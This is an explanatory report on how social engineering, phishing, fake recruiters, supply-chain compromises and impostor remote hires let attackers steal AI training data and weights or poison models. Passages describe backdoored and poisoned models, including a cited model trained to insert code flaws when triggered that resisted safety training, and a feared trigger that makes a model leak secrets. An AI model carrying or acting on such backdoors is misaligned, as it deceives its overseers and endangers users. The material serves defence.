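# Social engineering and physical access as routes to stealing training data and poisoning models

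## What machine-learning teams hold, and how attackers reach it through people and premises

Social engineering means deceiving or pressuring a person into giving access, information or help. Its most familiar form is phishing, in which the attacker sends a message that appears to come from someone trustworthy. Attackers can use social engineering, or physical access to offices, laptops and servers, to reach an artificial intelligence (AI) developer's data and models without first breaking the software that protects them.

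A machine-learning model learns from training data, which may be text, images, records or human ratings. Training produces the model's weights, a large set of numbers, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model. Attackers may want to copy the data or weights out of the organisation without permission, which security staff call exfiltration, or to damage a training run or a model. One way to do such damage is data poisoning, which means adding or altering training data so that the resulting model misbehaves. If the misbehaviour appears only when a chosen trigger is present, it is called a backdoor. In *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, Smith and Ingram (2025) reproduce an example from 2017 in which a model mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign when the sign carries a yellow square. The attacker may be an outsider or an insider, meaning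 an employee, intern or contractor who misuses access that the organisation gave them.

### Who can read and who can change the data, from collection to release

Much training data comes from public web pages or commercial aggregators. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, left training data out of its study of how to protect model weights, partly because developers lack exclusive control over such material. Anyone can read the public pages, and anyone who publishes a page that a crawler later collects can add to the training data. A small number of planted documents may be enough to create a backdoor. During collection, only the supplier and the staff who run the process can read a developer's private data, such as customer conversations or licensed archives.

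Contractors do much of the next step, labelling. They must read the material to label it, and their answers become training data, so they can both copy the data and alter it. An entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *Meta AI Chatbot Training Exposes User Data to Contractors* (2025), concerns contractors who reviewed conversations with Meta's chatbot and said they could see users' personal data, including selfies. Meta says it has safeguards.

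The paperwork around labelling can leak as well. TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* reports that the labelling company Scale AI ran projects for those three clients in Google Docs that anyone with the link could open and, in some cases, edit. Business Insider reviewed 85 documents, which held internal instructions, training data and project materials. An open link does not prove that a rival read the files or that anyone altered them. But if the editable files included instructions to labellers, an outsider could have influenced the labels without editing the dataset itself. Smith and Ingram cite work from 2023 in which researchers planted a backdoor by changing only the labels.

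Engineers then clean the data and convert it into a format suitable for training. Anyone who can edit the cleaning scripts can change every record at once without opening them. Smith and Ingram give the example of a tampered software library that adds noise to images or cuts text short.

Researchers write training code in notebooks, which are documents that combine code with its results, and run it on powerful machines that are often rented. Because this code reads the data and writes the weights, a person who can edit it can usually read the dataset too, and can alter what the model learns even if the dataset is read-only. The machines' administrators and the cloud provider's staff may also be able to access the memory and disks.

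Teams save the output of each training run to shared storage and the best models to a registry, a catalogue from which engineers pick versions for release. Colleagues need read access to both. Anyone who can overwrite a stored file can replace a finished model without interfering in its training. Backups and local copies give more people access, and they are often less well protected than the originals.

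Once a model is released, customers normally see only its answers, unless the developer publishes the weights. Engineers who compress the model to run on cheaper hardware can still change it. If the developer retrains on user input, the public regains some of the ability it had at the start to alter the training data.

### What one data scientist's account opens

Data scientists hold many of these permissions at once. They need broad access to data because part of their work is finding out which data is useful. They also run a lot of outside code. Smith and Ingram report that in late 2022 an attacker gave a malicious package the same name as a component of PyTorch, a popular training library, and some installations fetched the wrong one. It collected usernames, system settings and files from home directories, and sent them off. In early 2024, more than 100 malicious models turned up on Hugging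 Face, a site where developers share models. Their file format can run code as soon as somebody loads the file.

The working culture also helps attackers. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a second RAND report, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) note that AI researchers value openness and may mistake a probing question for professional interest. At conferences, they meet strangers who have good reasons to ask such questions. The systems are complicated enough that an attacker can easily find a plausible pretext for a technical request, and people who work from home can't check in person whether a colleague really sent an email.

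In *Becoming the trainer*, Hawkins shows how far an attacker can get with one set of credentials. Hawkins works for X-Force Red, an IBM team that attacks clients' systems at their request, and the scenarios come from that work. In one, the team starts with a phishing attack, gains higher privileges on the corporate network and moves to a data scientist's workstation. The login on that workstation opens a cloud notebook that contains, in plain text, the password for the server that tracks the company's models. With that password the team can download a model, even though the notebook service and the tracking server both work as designed.

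In another scenario, the team finds an access token on a shared drive. The team uses the token to get into the company's source code and change one project file. The company's automation then downloads the file and runs it on the training machine, which can hold more passwords and sometimes training data.

These are authorised exercises, so they show that a route works, not how often criminals take it. The theft scenarios end with stolen models rather than datasets, though Hawkins and Chris Thompson had covered the theft of training data from machine-learning platforms in a January 2025 white paper. Hawkins concludes that companies should treat machine-learning staff as business-critical users, on a par with database administrators.

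Hawkins also gives the minimum permissions for each attack, and these separate theft from poisoning rather neatly. To steal a model from Amazon's training service, the team needed to read the registry and read the storage behind it. To poison the model it needed one thing more, permission to write to the storage. Read access to the registry was still enough, because the registry entry stayed as it was while the file behind it changed. (The poisoning here consisted of hiding a program in the model file, which would run when somebody deployed the model. That is tampering with a finished model, and a different thing from data poisoning, which works through what the model learns.)

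Theft and poisoning leave different traces. A thief has to get a copy out, and RAND puts the weights of frontier models in the terabytes, which makes unauthorised copying easier to notice. A poisoner doesn't need to take anything out and may change only a few records or one line of a script. The effects may not appear until months later, in a model that other people trained.

Poisoning can also help attackers steal data. Security staff at leading AI companies told Brass-Gershovich and colleagues that they worry about an attacker poisoning training data so that the finished model, when triggered, copies confidential material to a less secure place. No such attack is known, but laboratory work supports the concern. Anthropic researchers trained a model to insert security flaws into its code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 instead of 2023, and standard safety training failed to remove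 the behavior.

### Why a permission check does not stop a deceived employee

An access control system checks whether an account has permission for a requested action. It therefore treats an employee who has been deceived or bribed, or who was hired under someone else's name, the same as any other employee with that permission.

This holds even for strict network designs. NIST's *Zero Trust Architecture*, a guide from the US standards institute, describes networks in which no user or device is trusted just for being inside the building. Such a design should keep a stolen account from reaching anything outside its normal scope, but the guide acknowledges that an attacker with valid credentials, or a malicious insider, may still reach whatever the account is allowed to. Its example is an attacker who has a human resources employee's login and company laptop and can open the employee database.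 An attacker with a data scientist's login and laptop could open the training set in the same way.

Multi-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity such as a code from a phone, reduces the risk from a stolen password. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that slightly more advanced social engineering gets past its most common versions. It also doesn't stop insiders, who can log in with their own passwords and phones.

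Software can still catch odd behaviour. NIST recommends comparing each request with the account's usual pattern and refusing those that fall outside it. I expect this to work less well for a data scientist than for a payroll clerk, because data scientists routinely read whole datasets and run unfamiliar code. An impostor who has just joined has no earlier pattern to compare with.

Data-loss prevention software, which monitors an organisation's systems for confidential files leaving them, has a similar limitation. It can flag an upload but cannot detect a photograph of a screen or a conversation over dinner.

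Software security also depends on the physical security of the machine. Encryption protects the data on a stolen disk, but Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a capable attacker who gets to a machine can plant a device, such as a keystroke recorder, and collect the password later. Smith and Ingram cite a 2021 laboratory attack in which researchers with physical access to a graphics processor recovered an entire model from the unencrypted traffic between the processor and the rest of the computer. Chip makers offer two partial defenses, though neither helps if the attacker has deceived someone with authorized access. Confidential computing encrypts data while the processor is using it, to keep it from the machine's operator. Attestation is a chip's signed statement of which hardware and software is running.

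The remaining measures limit what any one user can do, whether that user is an employee or an intruder. Least privilege gives each person only the access that their current task requires. Two-person authorisation requires a second person's approval for a sensitive action. Compartmentalisation divides information so that few people can see all of it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate the lack of compartmentalisation with an invented researcher, Dr Chen, whose company has secure logins and encrypted messages but no internal divisions. An attacker who phishes any employee's account there can open the same repositories as every employee.

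### RAND's 44 attack routes and five classes of attacker

In July 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues published the fullest catalogue of routes into an AI developer. It lists 44 routes in nine categories: running unauthorised code (3), compromising existing credentials (3), undermining the access control system (2), bypassing it (2), attacks specific to AI (5), human intelligence (7), nontrivial access to data or networks (9), unauthorised physical access (9) and supply chain attacks (4).

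Human intelligence is the spy's term for working through people. An attacker can bribe employees or persuade them to cooperate, which is easier with someone who already has a grievance or a cause. Extortion often begins with coaxing a person into a small breach, which the attacker then threatens to report. Seduction involves a long romantic relationship with someone who has access. In candidate placement, the attacker trains an agent to win a job at the target. Organisational leverage targets the company as a whole, through investments or grants that look innocent until the investor uses them to force access. Former employees take knowledge with them, sometimes without realising that it is confidential. In elicitation, the attacker draws out confidential information through apparently casual conversation.

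The nine physical routes run from the trivial to the warlike:

- direct access to servers or devices, for instance by posing as a cleaner or a maintenance worker
- access to devices elsewhere, in homes, hotel rooms or airports
- planting portable devices, such as USB sticks, for staff to find and plug in
- removing computers or storage from the premises
- evading locks, cameras and badge readers
- penetrating the protective hardware inside a device
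- shoulder surfing, or reading a screen in passing
- armed break-in
- military takeover of a facility

Attackers can steal sensitive information simply by looking at it, which is known as shoulder surfing. In a 2016 experiment across 46 companies, hired testers succeeded in 91 percent of their attempts.

More of the catalogue concerns people and premises than the category names suggest. Social engineering is listed under credentials, hidden room recorders under nontrivial access, and front companies under supply chain attacks. Six of the 44 routes are new since RAND's work on model weights. Five of those involve talking to, watching or listening to people, and the sixth involves poisoning training data to smuggle out secrets.

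RAND sorts attackers by operational capacity, from OC1 to OC5, and matches each class with a security level, which is a set of measures meant to stop attackers of that class.

| Class | People and time | Budget per operation | Starting position |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateur | One person with limited expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | No infrastructure or access |
| OC2, professional opportunist | One capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Own infrastructure, no access |
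| OC3, crime syndicate or insider | Ten experienced professionals, several months | Up to $1 million | Major infrastructure; insiders have fewer resources but real access |
| OC4, standard state operation | 100 people from several professions, a year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state support |
| OC5, top-priority state operation | 1,000 people, years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built over decades |

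RAND puts a single disgruntled employee and a criminal organisation in the same class, OC3, because a robust defence against either costs about the same.

Twenty experts contributed to the 2026 assessment, ten of them in person at a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025. They rated several routes as feasible for every class of attacker, including OC1. These routes included social engineering, exposed credentials, misconfigured systems and former employees. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues attribute this to defenders' mistakes, which let attackers succeed with little skill. Participants named human intelligence as their highest-priority concern.

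These scores are judgements, not counts of incidents. The group included three specialists in human intelligence and one AI researcher, and the published report has no table of the individual scores. The 2024 study defines a score more explicitly, as roughly the chance that a single operation succeeds against an average technology company with only basic security. Success means real progress towards the weights, not necessarily possession of them. Because each score covers one operation, repeated attempts raise the risk. If each attempt has a 5 percent chance, fifty independent attempts have a 92 percent chance of at least one success. Incident counts would also be flawed, since national security experts told RAND that most of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. The same study found wide disagreement over human and physical routes and much less over digital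 ones, although the experts generally agreed that insiders are a significant risk.

A second limit is that neither report focuses on training data. The 2024 report concerns the theft of weights and leaves data poisoning out of its list. The 2026 report concerns algorithmic know-how, which includes methods for curating data but not the raw datasets, and it deals mainly with secrecy rather than tampering. Applying either report to training data is therefore an inference. The inference looks sound for routes that give the attacker an account or a machine, because datasets sit behind the same logins and on the same disks, and an account with write permission can be used to poison data as well as steal it. It is weaker for routes that only let the attacker listen or look, because an overheard conversation can reveal a training method, but someone who overhears talk about a dataset still has to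 get access to the files.

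## Phishing emails and fake recruiters aimed at AI staff

In May 2024, fewer than ten people received an email from someone who claimed to have had problems with an AI tool. The sender used a free email account, wanted to reach "technical personnel" and attached a zip file that supposedly contained the details. The file contained a remote access trojan, a program that lets an outsider control the computer it runs on. The email security company Proofpoint reported in its *Security Brief* that all the recipients appeared to have a direct connection to a single leading US AI organisation, which it did not name.

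Proofpoint had not named the target, but in October OpenAI's case study *SweetSpecter* (2024) reported that a group had phished the company's employees that May while posing as a ChatGPT user who needed support. The attachment, "some problems.zip", is also on Proofpoint's list of file names, and OpenAI credited Proofpoint for the image of the email in its case study. The two accounts almost certainly describe the same campaign.

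The attackers could have chosen their targets using public information. Almost all the addresses in the group's known campaigns appeared to be public, and Proofpoint's analysts used open sources to link the recipients to the AI organisation. Such narrow targeting is rare in phishing but fits this group's habits. Proofpoint had seen only a handful of campaigns with the same trojan since late 2023, and their targets included a US telecommunications company, an international media organisation and a South Asian government body.

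A complaint about a product is a good pretext for targeting AI staff, because people who build a tool have a professional reason to open a file of error messages. Whoever first reads a request meant for technical staff may also forward it to a colleague with better access, who then receives it from someone they know. Researchers can expect other pretexts too. Cisco's threat research group, Talos, found that attackers had used a conference registration form and the abstract of a conference paper as bait to deliver the same trojan.

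### From the attachment to control of the machine

The zip file held a shortcut, a small file that tells Windows to run something else. Opening the shortcut started a script, which displayed a document listing error and service messages from ChatGPT, roughly what the email had promised. In the background, the script decrypted and loaded the trojan, called SugarGh0st.

SugarGh0st then added an entry to the Windows registry so that it would start again after a reboot. The entry was called CTFM0N.exe, the name of a genuine Windows program with a zero in place of the letter O. The trojan contacted the attackers' server at intervals and carried out the commands it received. It could record keystrokes, take screenshots and copy files out. Proofpoint did not consider any of this technically sophisticated.

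A trojan of this kind on a researcher's work computer could have read every dataset and script the researcher could open, and recorded passwords the researcher typed. It could also have altered any files the researcher had permission to change, including training data. In Hawkins's exercise, described above, phishing also led to the theft of a model. The same infection on a support employee's computer would have exposed less, perhaps customer conversations and internal messages. OpenAI hasn't said what jobs its targeted employees did.

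### How good the evidence is for a Chinese group

Proofpoint calls the group UNK_SweetSpecter. The UNK prefix marks a cluster of activity that its analysts have not observed enough to give a permanent number. Proofpoint suspects that the operators speak Chinese, partly because SugarGh0st is a customised version of Gh0st RAT, an older trojan that Chinese-speaking attackers typically use. Cisco Talos also found traces of the Chinese language in its initial analysis, and Proofpoint found them again in the group's earlier campaigns. Proofpoint had no other evidence for the attribution.

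The evidence about who ran the campaign is fairly thin. Other attackers can obtain Gh0st RAT, and one of the files in the May attachment had already appeared in attacks unrelated to SugarGh0st. Cisco Talos itself took the AI campaign as a sign that SugarGh0st was spreading to new kinds of target, and the more widely a tool spreads, the less it helps investigators identify who is using it. Investigators also can't tell who paid for the work from language traces, which only show what language somebody worked in.

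Proofpoint also inferred the motive. It thought the attackers probably wanted non-public information about generative AI, judging by the bait, the recipients and the sender's interest in a particular piece of software. It noted that the campaign coincided with a Reuters report of 8 May 2024 on American plans to limit Chinese access to the technology. Proofpoint's own file list dates the first sighting of the attachment to the same day, so the attackers can hardly have prepared the campaign in response to the article, although they may have been responding to the policy behind it.

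OpenAI goes a little further and refers to a "suspected China-based adversary", but it relies on an assessment by an unnamed "credible source". China's government has repeatedly denied US allegations that organisations in the country carry out cyberattacks (Bloomberg, 2024).

### What stopped the emails

OpenAI learned of the campaign from an outside tip. Its security team then contacted the employees the attackers seemed to have targeted and found that existing controls had kept the emails out of their corporate inboxes.

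The attackers also wrote to employees' personal addresses, which a company's mail filter does not cover. OpenAI's full threat report, *Influence and cyber operations* (2024), calls the attempts on both kinds of address unsuccessful, but the only control it describes is the one on corporate mail. The personal emails may have failed because of another provider's filter, a wary employee or luck. The case is therefore decent, though self-reported, evidence that a corporate filter can stop a malicious attachment, but weak evidence that AI staff recognise malicious emails that reach them.

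A trojan on an employee's personal computer would have started outside OpenAI's network, but it could still have captured work passwords or read work files if the employee used that computer for work. OpenAI was already concerned about insiders and staff who could be manipulated. It had advertised for an insider risk investigator a week before Proofpoint published its findings, according to *Artificial intelligence experts are under cyberattack* from the news site Axios.

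OpenAI also found ChatGPT accounts that used the same infrastructure as the phishing campaign. Their users had asked for help with scripts and software flaws, for attachment names that would get past filters, and for variations on a job recruitment message. OpenAI concluded that ChatGPT gave them nothing they couldn't have found elsewhere.

### Recruiters who send a coding test

A recruitment message is the usual opening of two North Korean operations against software developers. One is a campaign called Contagious Interview, and a group called Slow Pisces runs the other. (In both, the attackers pose as employers, whereas the next section deals with attackers who apply for jobs.)

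Slow Pisces contacts developers on LinkedIn. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that the supposed recruiter first sends a harmless PDF with a job description. Developers who apply then receive a question sheet with ordinary programming tasks and a "real project", which is a link to code on the code-sharing site GitHub.

In one case the project was a program for analysing share prices, which the attackers had adapted from a legitimate one. Most of the code was benign. It fetched data from two Wikipedia pages and from a third web address, which belonged to the attackers and had a similar-looking name. Their server normally returned a genuine list of companies. It sent malware only to people whom the attackers had validated as targets, probably by checking details such as network address, location and time of day. The program read the response with a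 function that can run instructions hidden in the data. Because the malware came from the server, a careful developer could inspect the whole project without finding it. The only clue was the use of that function, whose documentation recommends a safer version for untrusted data.

The Contagious Interview campaign has been running since at least December 2022, and Microsoft was still seeing it among its customers in March 2026. Its recruiters claim to represent cryptocurrency trading firms or providers of AI products (Microsoft, 2026). They hold technical discussions, set an assignment and follow up on it. The candidate downloads and runs a package, which installs the malware. In a newer version, the candidate only has to open the project in Visual Studio Code, a popular code editor, and agree to trust its author when prompted. The editor then automatically runs a task that the attackers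 have placed in the project. Other candidates land on a fake screening website, which displays an invented technical error with instructions to paste in a command to fix it.

Email filters have little to detect in a fake-recruiter attack. The conversation starts on LinkedIn, the PDF contains no malware, and the code comes from GitHub or a similar site, which a software company can't easily block because its engineers need it every day. The candidate downloads the malware, perhaps often on a home computer, where the employer's filters don't apply.

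Running a stranger's code also feels normal to engineers, because modern software consists largely of other people's packages and real employers set coding tests. Candidates may worry that refusing to run a test will make them look difficult or slow. Microsoft adds that job seekers are highly motivated, short of time and inclined to trust the hiring process. Machine-learning staff, who routinely run outside code, are probably no more cautious than other developers.

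The malware looks for files that would give attackers access to a company's systems. A program that Unit 42 recovered from a Mac copied the saved-password database, the keys for logging in to other machines, and the configuration files for Amazon's and Google's cloud services and for Kubernetes, a system that runs programs across many computers. The attackers probably used these files to decide whether to pursue the victim further. If not, they could end the program and leave almost no trace, because it ran mostly in memory. The most common malware in Contagious Interview also searches for source code, documents and images, and monitors the clipboard.

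On a machine-learning engineer's computer, files like these could give the attackers direct access to training data in cloud storage, which they could copy or, with write permission, poison.

None of the accounts of these campaigns cited here identifies a machine-learning victim. Unit 42 describes attacks on cryptocurrency developers by a group whose main aim is to raise money for the North Korean regime. Microsoft lists developers at enterprise solution providers and at media and communications firms. Researchers at the security company Validin discovered the closest match, a fake job platform aimed at AI developers, software engineers and cryptocurrency professionals. ThreatCluster's *North Korean Fake Job Platform Targets U.S. AI Professionals*, which summarises their findings, describes the targets but identifies nobody who fell for it. A reporter for Indicator, a publication on digital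 deception, followed another such scam through a series of fake companies. One was called Keras Labs, and Keras is also a well-known machine-learning library. The operators had begun to recruit real people as intermediaries, which makes the old advice to insist on a live conversation less useful.

Unit 42 considers strict separation of work and personal devices the most effective defence. Microsoft recommends that people run coding tests in an isolated environment, such as a virtual machine that they delete afterwards, and never on a work computer with access to internal code. Both recommendations are sound, but an employee applying for a job elsewhere is unlikely to ask their current employer's security team for a safe place to do the test.

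### The staged meeting that compromised axios

An attacker can get into many companies by deceiving one person whose code they all use. On 31 March 2026, this happened to axios, a package that JavaScript programs use to send requests to web servers. Developers download it nearly 100 million times a week, according to The Hacker News (2026).

Jason Saayman, the lead maintainer of the open-source project Axios, has confirmed that attackers deceived him. *Axios Supply-Chain Attack* (Solar Designer, 2026), a message to a security mailing list, reproduces his account. About two weeks before the attack, they contacted him posing as a company's founder, having copied the founder's likeness and the company's branding. They invited him to a Slack workspace with channels containing the company's LinkedIn posts and profiles of its supposed team and of other open-source maintainers. They then scheduled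 a Microsoft Teams meeting, which several people seemed to attend. He saw a message that something on his computer was out of date. He assumed it was related to Teams and installed the missing item, which was a remote access trojan.

That gave the attackers his login for npm, the registry that distributes JavaScript packages. Feross Aboukhadijeh, who runs the software security company Socket, thinks two-factor authentication would not have stopped them. A second factor is checked at login, but someone who controls the computer can use sessions that are already open and access tokens stored on the disk. He told The Hacker News that the same trojan would also expose cloud credentials and saved passwords.

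The attackers published one altered version of axios at 00:21 UTC and another around 01:00. Each pulled in another package that installed a further trojan on Windows, Mac or Linux machines. Users soon noticed and posted warnings, but the attackers used Saayman's account to delete them. Another contributor alerted npm, which removed both versions at 03:15.

Saayman was one of many targets. The Hacker News names six maintainers of other widely used packages who received similar approaches, as did Socket's own engineers. Pelle Wessman accepted an invitation to record a podcast, but refused to install the app offered on the fake recording site. The attackers then asked him to type in a command. When he refused that too, they deleted the conversation and cut off contact. Jean Burellier, who contributes to the Node.js project, declined a supposed Teams update and suggested another time for the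 call, and the attackers removed him from the Slack workspace. Both men protected themselves by refusing, but the attackers needed only one maintainer of a popular package to comply.

The attribution is firmer than for the OpenAI emails. *North Korea-Nexus Threat Actor Compromises Widely Used Axios NPM Package* (Larsen, Lenz and colleagues, 2026), a Google analysis, attributes the compromise to UNC1069, a financially motivated group linked to North Korea, based on a trojan that developed from one the group had used before and on connections to its earlier infrastructure. Microsoft (2026) separately blames a North Korean state group, which it calls Sapphire Sleet. Saayman recognised a method that Google had described in an earlier case, in which UNC1069 used a hijacked Telegram account, a fake Zoom meeting and, reportedly, AI-generated video to deceive its victim.

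On any machine that installed the altered package, the attackers could list folders and run any command. If the machine was used to prepare training data, they could have copied or changed whatever the infected account could access. No account of the attack reports that they did. Most training code is in Python, so axios is more likely to be used in the websites and build tools around a model, including the web pages where contractors label data. But the Python packages that AI developers use are exposed to similar attacks. Larsen and colleagues mention that a different group had recently poisoned LiteLLM, a package for sending requests to language models, to steal credentials. Datadog Security Labs, the research arm of a monitoring company that was affected by the axios attack, considers the two campaigns unrelated.

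### What the axios attack exposed at OpenAI

OpenAI was among the companies that ran the altered package. OpenAI explains in *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) that an automated process downloaded the package while preparing Mac applications for release. The process had access to the certificate OpenAI uses to sign ChatGPT Desktop, its coding tool Codex and other Mac programs so that customers' computers can recognise them as genuine.

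With that certificate, the attackers could have signed their own program and passed it off as OpenAI's. A forged copy of Codex would have been especially useful to them, since programmers run it on computers that hold their source code. OpenAI concluded from the timing and order of the steps that the attackers had probably not obtained the certificate. It replaced the certificate anyway and hired an outside firm to help investigate. It found no evidence that anyone had accessed user data, compromised its intellectual property or altered its software.

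OpenAI blamed a configuration mistake. Its process referred to an outside component by a label that can move to a newer version, instead of specifying one exact version. It also had no minimum age for new packages. A one-day waiting period would have kept out the altered axios, which npm removed within three hours. That simple setting could have protected OpenAI from a deception that took place in somebody else's video call.

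The company was still introducing these settings in May 2026 when a malicious version of TanStack, another set of JavaScript packages, infected two employees' computers that had not yet received them. The settings would have blocked the download. According to OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026), the attackers got into some of the internal code repositories that the two employees could open and took a limited amount of credential material. OpenAI says they took no other information or code, and it found no sign that they had used the credentials. Its account doesn't mention anyone being deceived, so this counts as a software attack unless further details emerge. However, it shows that an intruder on an OpenAI employee's computer could reach internal repositories, including some that contained the signing certificates for the company's products.

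## False job applicants hired as remote engineers

An attacker hired as a developer gets a laptop, an account and a list of tasks from the company, so they don't have to trick anyone into opening a file. RAND's catalogue calls this route candidate placement. The best-documented example is a North Korean scheme in which IT workers take remote jobs abroad under false names and send most of their pay to the regime. Most of these workers seem to apply wherever the pay is good, rather than train for one particular target.

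The most complete account of the method is a Massachusetts indictment that the Justice Department (2025) made public in June 2025. Its claims are allegations, but two of the scheme's American helpers have since pleaded guilty.

### How the applicant gets past each check

In December 2022, one of the workers applied for a remote job at a Californian software company under the name of "Thomas H.", a real American whose identity the group had stolen.

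The group tested its stolen identities before using them, looking up more than 700 Americans over two years through a commercial background-check service. An employer's own check typically covers only criminal records and past jobs, according to *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda from the security company Irregular, RAND and others. Such a check can confirm that Thomas H. exists and has no convictions without showing that he is the applicant.

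He supplied copies of a fake California driving licence and a fake Social Security card, then signed the federal form on which new employees declare that they are allowed to work in the United States. The group made its forgeries by combining stolen details with the workers' own photographs, so that the face on a licence would match the face on a video call. It also set up shell companies with websites, which made the workers look like staff of genuine American software firms.

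The indictment doesn't describe the interviews, but other sources do. In a July 2026 talk reported in IBTimes UK's *FBI Probe Reveals North Korean IT Contractor Worked for US Federal Agency*, FBI official Todd Hemmen said the workers used AI to write CVs, make identity documents and produce deepfakes, which are synthetic images or video that pass for a real person. As employers tightened their recruitment, some workers began paying real people to attend interviews in their place, according to Realtid's *Presterade bäst på bolaget*, a Swedish article based on Financial Times reporting.

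*The Women Behind North Korea's IT Worker Operations* (McKenzie, 2026) describes a group that recruited "callers" for their spoken English and left the programming to others. One caller with no technical skills met a client's chief executive within days of joining. This is one researcher's account, based on access to the group's Slack workspaces. If it is right, an employer can interview a real person live and still not know who will do the work.

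"Thomas H." got the job in January 2023 and asked the company to send his laptop to a house in New Jersey. The house belonged to Kejia Wang, who managed the American side of the scheme. Wang passed the laptop to another helper, Zhenxing Wang, who logged in and installed remote desktop software so that someone elsewhere could control it. Investigators use the term "laptop farm" for a home where helpers keep many such machines running. Whoever controls the laptop remotely then connects to the employer's network from a company device with an American address, which satisfies both a rule that only company devices may log in and a rule that blocks foreign connections.

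The delivery address was a clue, because "Thomas H." had said he lived in California. For all six hires the indictment describes in detail, the laptop went to a different state from the one where the applicant claimed to live.

"Thomas H." directed his salary to an account at a US bank, from which the money went to an online account that a defendant in Taiwan had opened. In September 2023, an employee of a payment company asked Kejia Wang why another false worker's wages were arriving in the account of one of Wang's shell companies. Wang replied that the man was his employee, outsourced to the client. Victim companies kept paying into the account until August 2024.

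### Why the work then looks authorised

Once the laptop is running, the impostor uses a valid account to do tasks that a manager assigned. Prosecutors call the access unauthorised because the company gave its permission to a man it believed to be Thomas H., but the company's systems can't distinguish it from authorised access. Over time, monitoring software comes to classify the impostor's habits as normal.

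Managers may also be satisfied with a false applicant's work. When Jamie Collier of Google's threat intelligence group told a client that one of its staff was a North Korean operative, the client asked whether he was sure, because the man was one of its best employees. "Thomas H." stayed on the payroll for more than fifteen months and earned about $199,000. The company lost another $282,000, including repairs and legal fees.

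A security team could look for the remote-control software, but the helpers could avoid installing it by using a KVM switch. This device connects to a computer's keyboard, video and mouse ports and lets somebody operate the computer from elsewhere. When one laptop arrived in California, Kejia Wang told the helper there not to install remote-access software yet, and three weeks later had the helper attach a KVM switch. A scan for suspicious programs would have found nothing until the helper installed one at the end of March 2024.

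### The Justice Department's actions of June 2025

On 30 June 2025 the Justice Department announced two indictments, an arrest, a plea agreement and searches of 29 known or suspected laptop farms in 16 states. Agents had searched eight of the sites in October 2024, recovering more than 70 laptops and remote-access devices. They searched the other 21 in June 2025 and seized about 137 laptops.

The Massachusetts group used the identities of more than 80 Americans to get jobs at more than 100 US companies between 2021 and October 2024. The jobs brought in more than $5 million and cost the companies at least $3 million in legal fees, repairs and other losses. Six American helpers received at least $696,000 in total. One person who hosted laptops for the group was on active duty in the US military and held a Secret clearance. Investigators seized 29 financial accounts, but these held tens of thousands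 of dollars because much of the money had already gone abroad.

Kejia Wang was sentenced to nine years in prison and Zhenxing Wang to seven years and eight months, according to the Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme* (April 2026). The other eight defendants were still at large.

NBC News reports that Christina Chapman, an Arizona resident, was sentenced to more than eight years in prison for her part in a larger operation, in which she helped workers who reached over 300 US organisations and earned more than $17 million.

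### Three false engineers at an AI defence contractor

The Massachusetts indictment describes one victim, "Company C", as a Californian defence contractor that develops AI-powered equipment and technologies. The company hired three false engineers in about six weeks. Two, "Lan Duc N." and "William D.", applied on 7 December 2023, and the third, "Christopher M.", applied in January. The group had already used the "Lan Duc N." identity for a job at a Massachusetts semiconductor distributor, which paid wages until late November.

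On 19 January 2024 Zhenxing Wang installed two remote desktop programs on the laptop issued to "Lan Duc N.". Between that day and 2 April, somebody abroad used the laptop to download technical data from Company C's servers. Some of the data was marked as controlled under ITAR, the American rules on exporting military technology. Company C fired "Christopher M." on about 3 April, and all three received their last wages around the same time. The indictment contains no account of how they were discovered.

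The court papers therefore support the reports of a theft, but they don't mention training data, model weights or model code. "Technical data" could include these, or it could mean drawings and test results. They also don't show where the files went. No one has stood trial for taking them, and none of the five counts in the indictment is for stealing them. The two Wangs pleaded guilty to conspiring to commit fraud and launder money, and in Kejia Wang's case also to commit identity theft.

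Company C's identity checks failed, and so did its controls on downloads. ITAR generally limits controlled data to US citizens, permanent residents and a few other groups, so the company needed to know who its engineers were. Each engineer had given it a signed declaration of citizenship and copies of two identity documents, but the declarations and documents were all false. The downloads then went on for more than ten weeks. Copying technical files from the company's server to a company laptop looks like normal work for an engineer, so a monitoring tool would have had to detect that he was taking more than his task required.

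The operation also paid for itself through wages. Company C paid the three false engineers about $77,000 and then lost about $106,000 more, including the cost of cleaning up its network and devices.

According to the indictment, the group looked for jobs at defence contractors, among other employers, so it may have chosen Company C for its technology. But it may have applied there three times only because it had found that the company's checks were weak.

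### What Anthropic found in August 2025

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes North Korean workers who used its model, Claude, to get and keep remote jobs at technology companies. They used it to invent careers and portfolios, fit CVs to job descriptions, prepare for interviews and get live help during coding tests. Once hired, they relied on it to write code and messages to colleagues. About 80 percent of their use looked like the work of people who already had jobs.

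Front-end development, which means building the parts of a website or app that users see, made up 61 percent of the activity. General programming made up 26 percent, interview preparation 10 percent and server-side work 3 percent. Machine learning had no separate category. Front-end developers normally have less access to training data than data scientists do.

According to Anthropic, these workers appeared unable to write code or communicate professionally without Claude. North Korea used to train its IT workers for years at elite universities, which limited how many it could send. Anthropic (2025) says AI has eliminated that limit.

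That may go too far. Anthropic's data comes from what people ask Claude, so a skilled worker who seldom needs help would hardly appear in it. The workers in the Massachusetts case began getting jobs in 2021, before chatbots could do much of this work for them. AI probably lets more people pass a coding test and hold more than one job, so passing a remote test is weaker evidence of skill than it used to be.

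Anthropic banned the accounts and shared its findings with the authorities. It did not name the employers, and it relied on public reporting to say that some were Fortune 500 companies.

### Later cases and AI companies

None of the cases described here involves a named AI laboratory. Gekker and colleagues treat deceptive remote hiring as a threat to such laboratories, but their North Korean example concerns IT jobs in general. The experts quoted by Realtid consider AI and machine-learning jobs particularly exposed, which is plausible because the scheme favours well-paid, fully remote work. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) warns developers that even world-class personnel security can't eliminate the risk from foreign agents.

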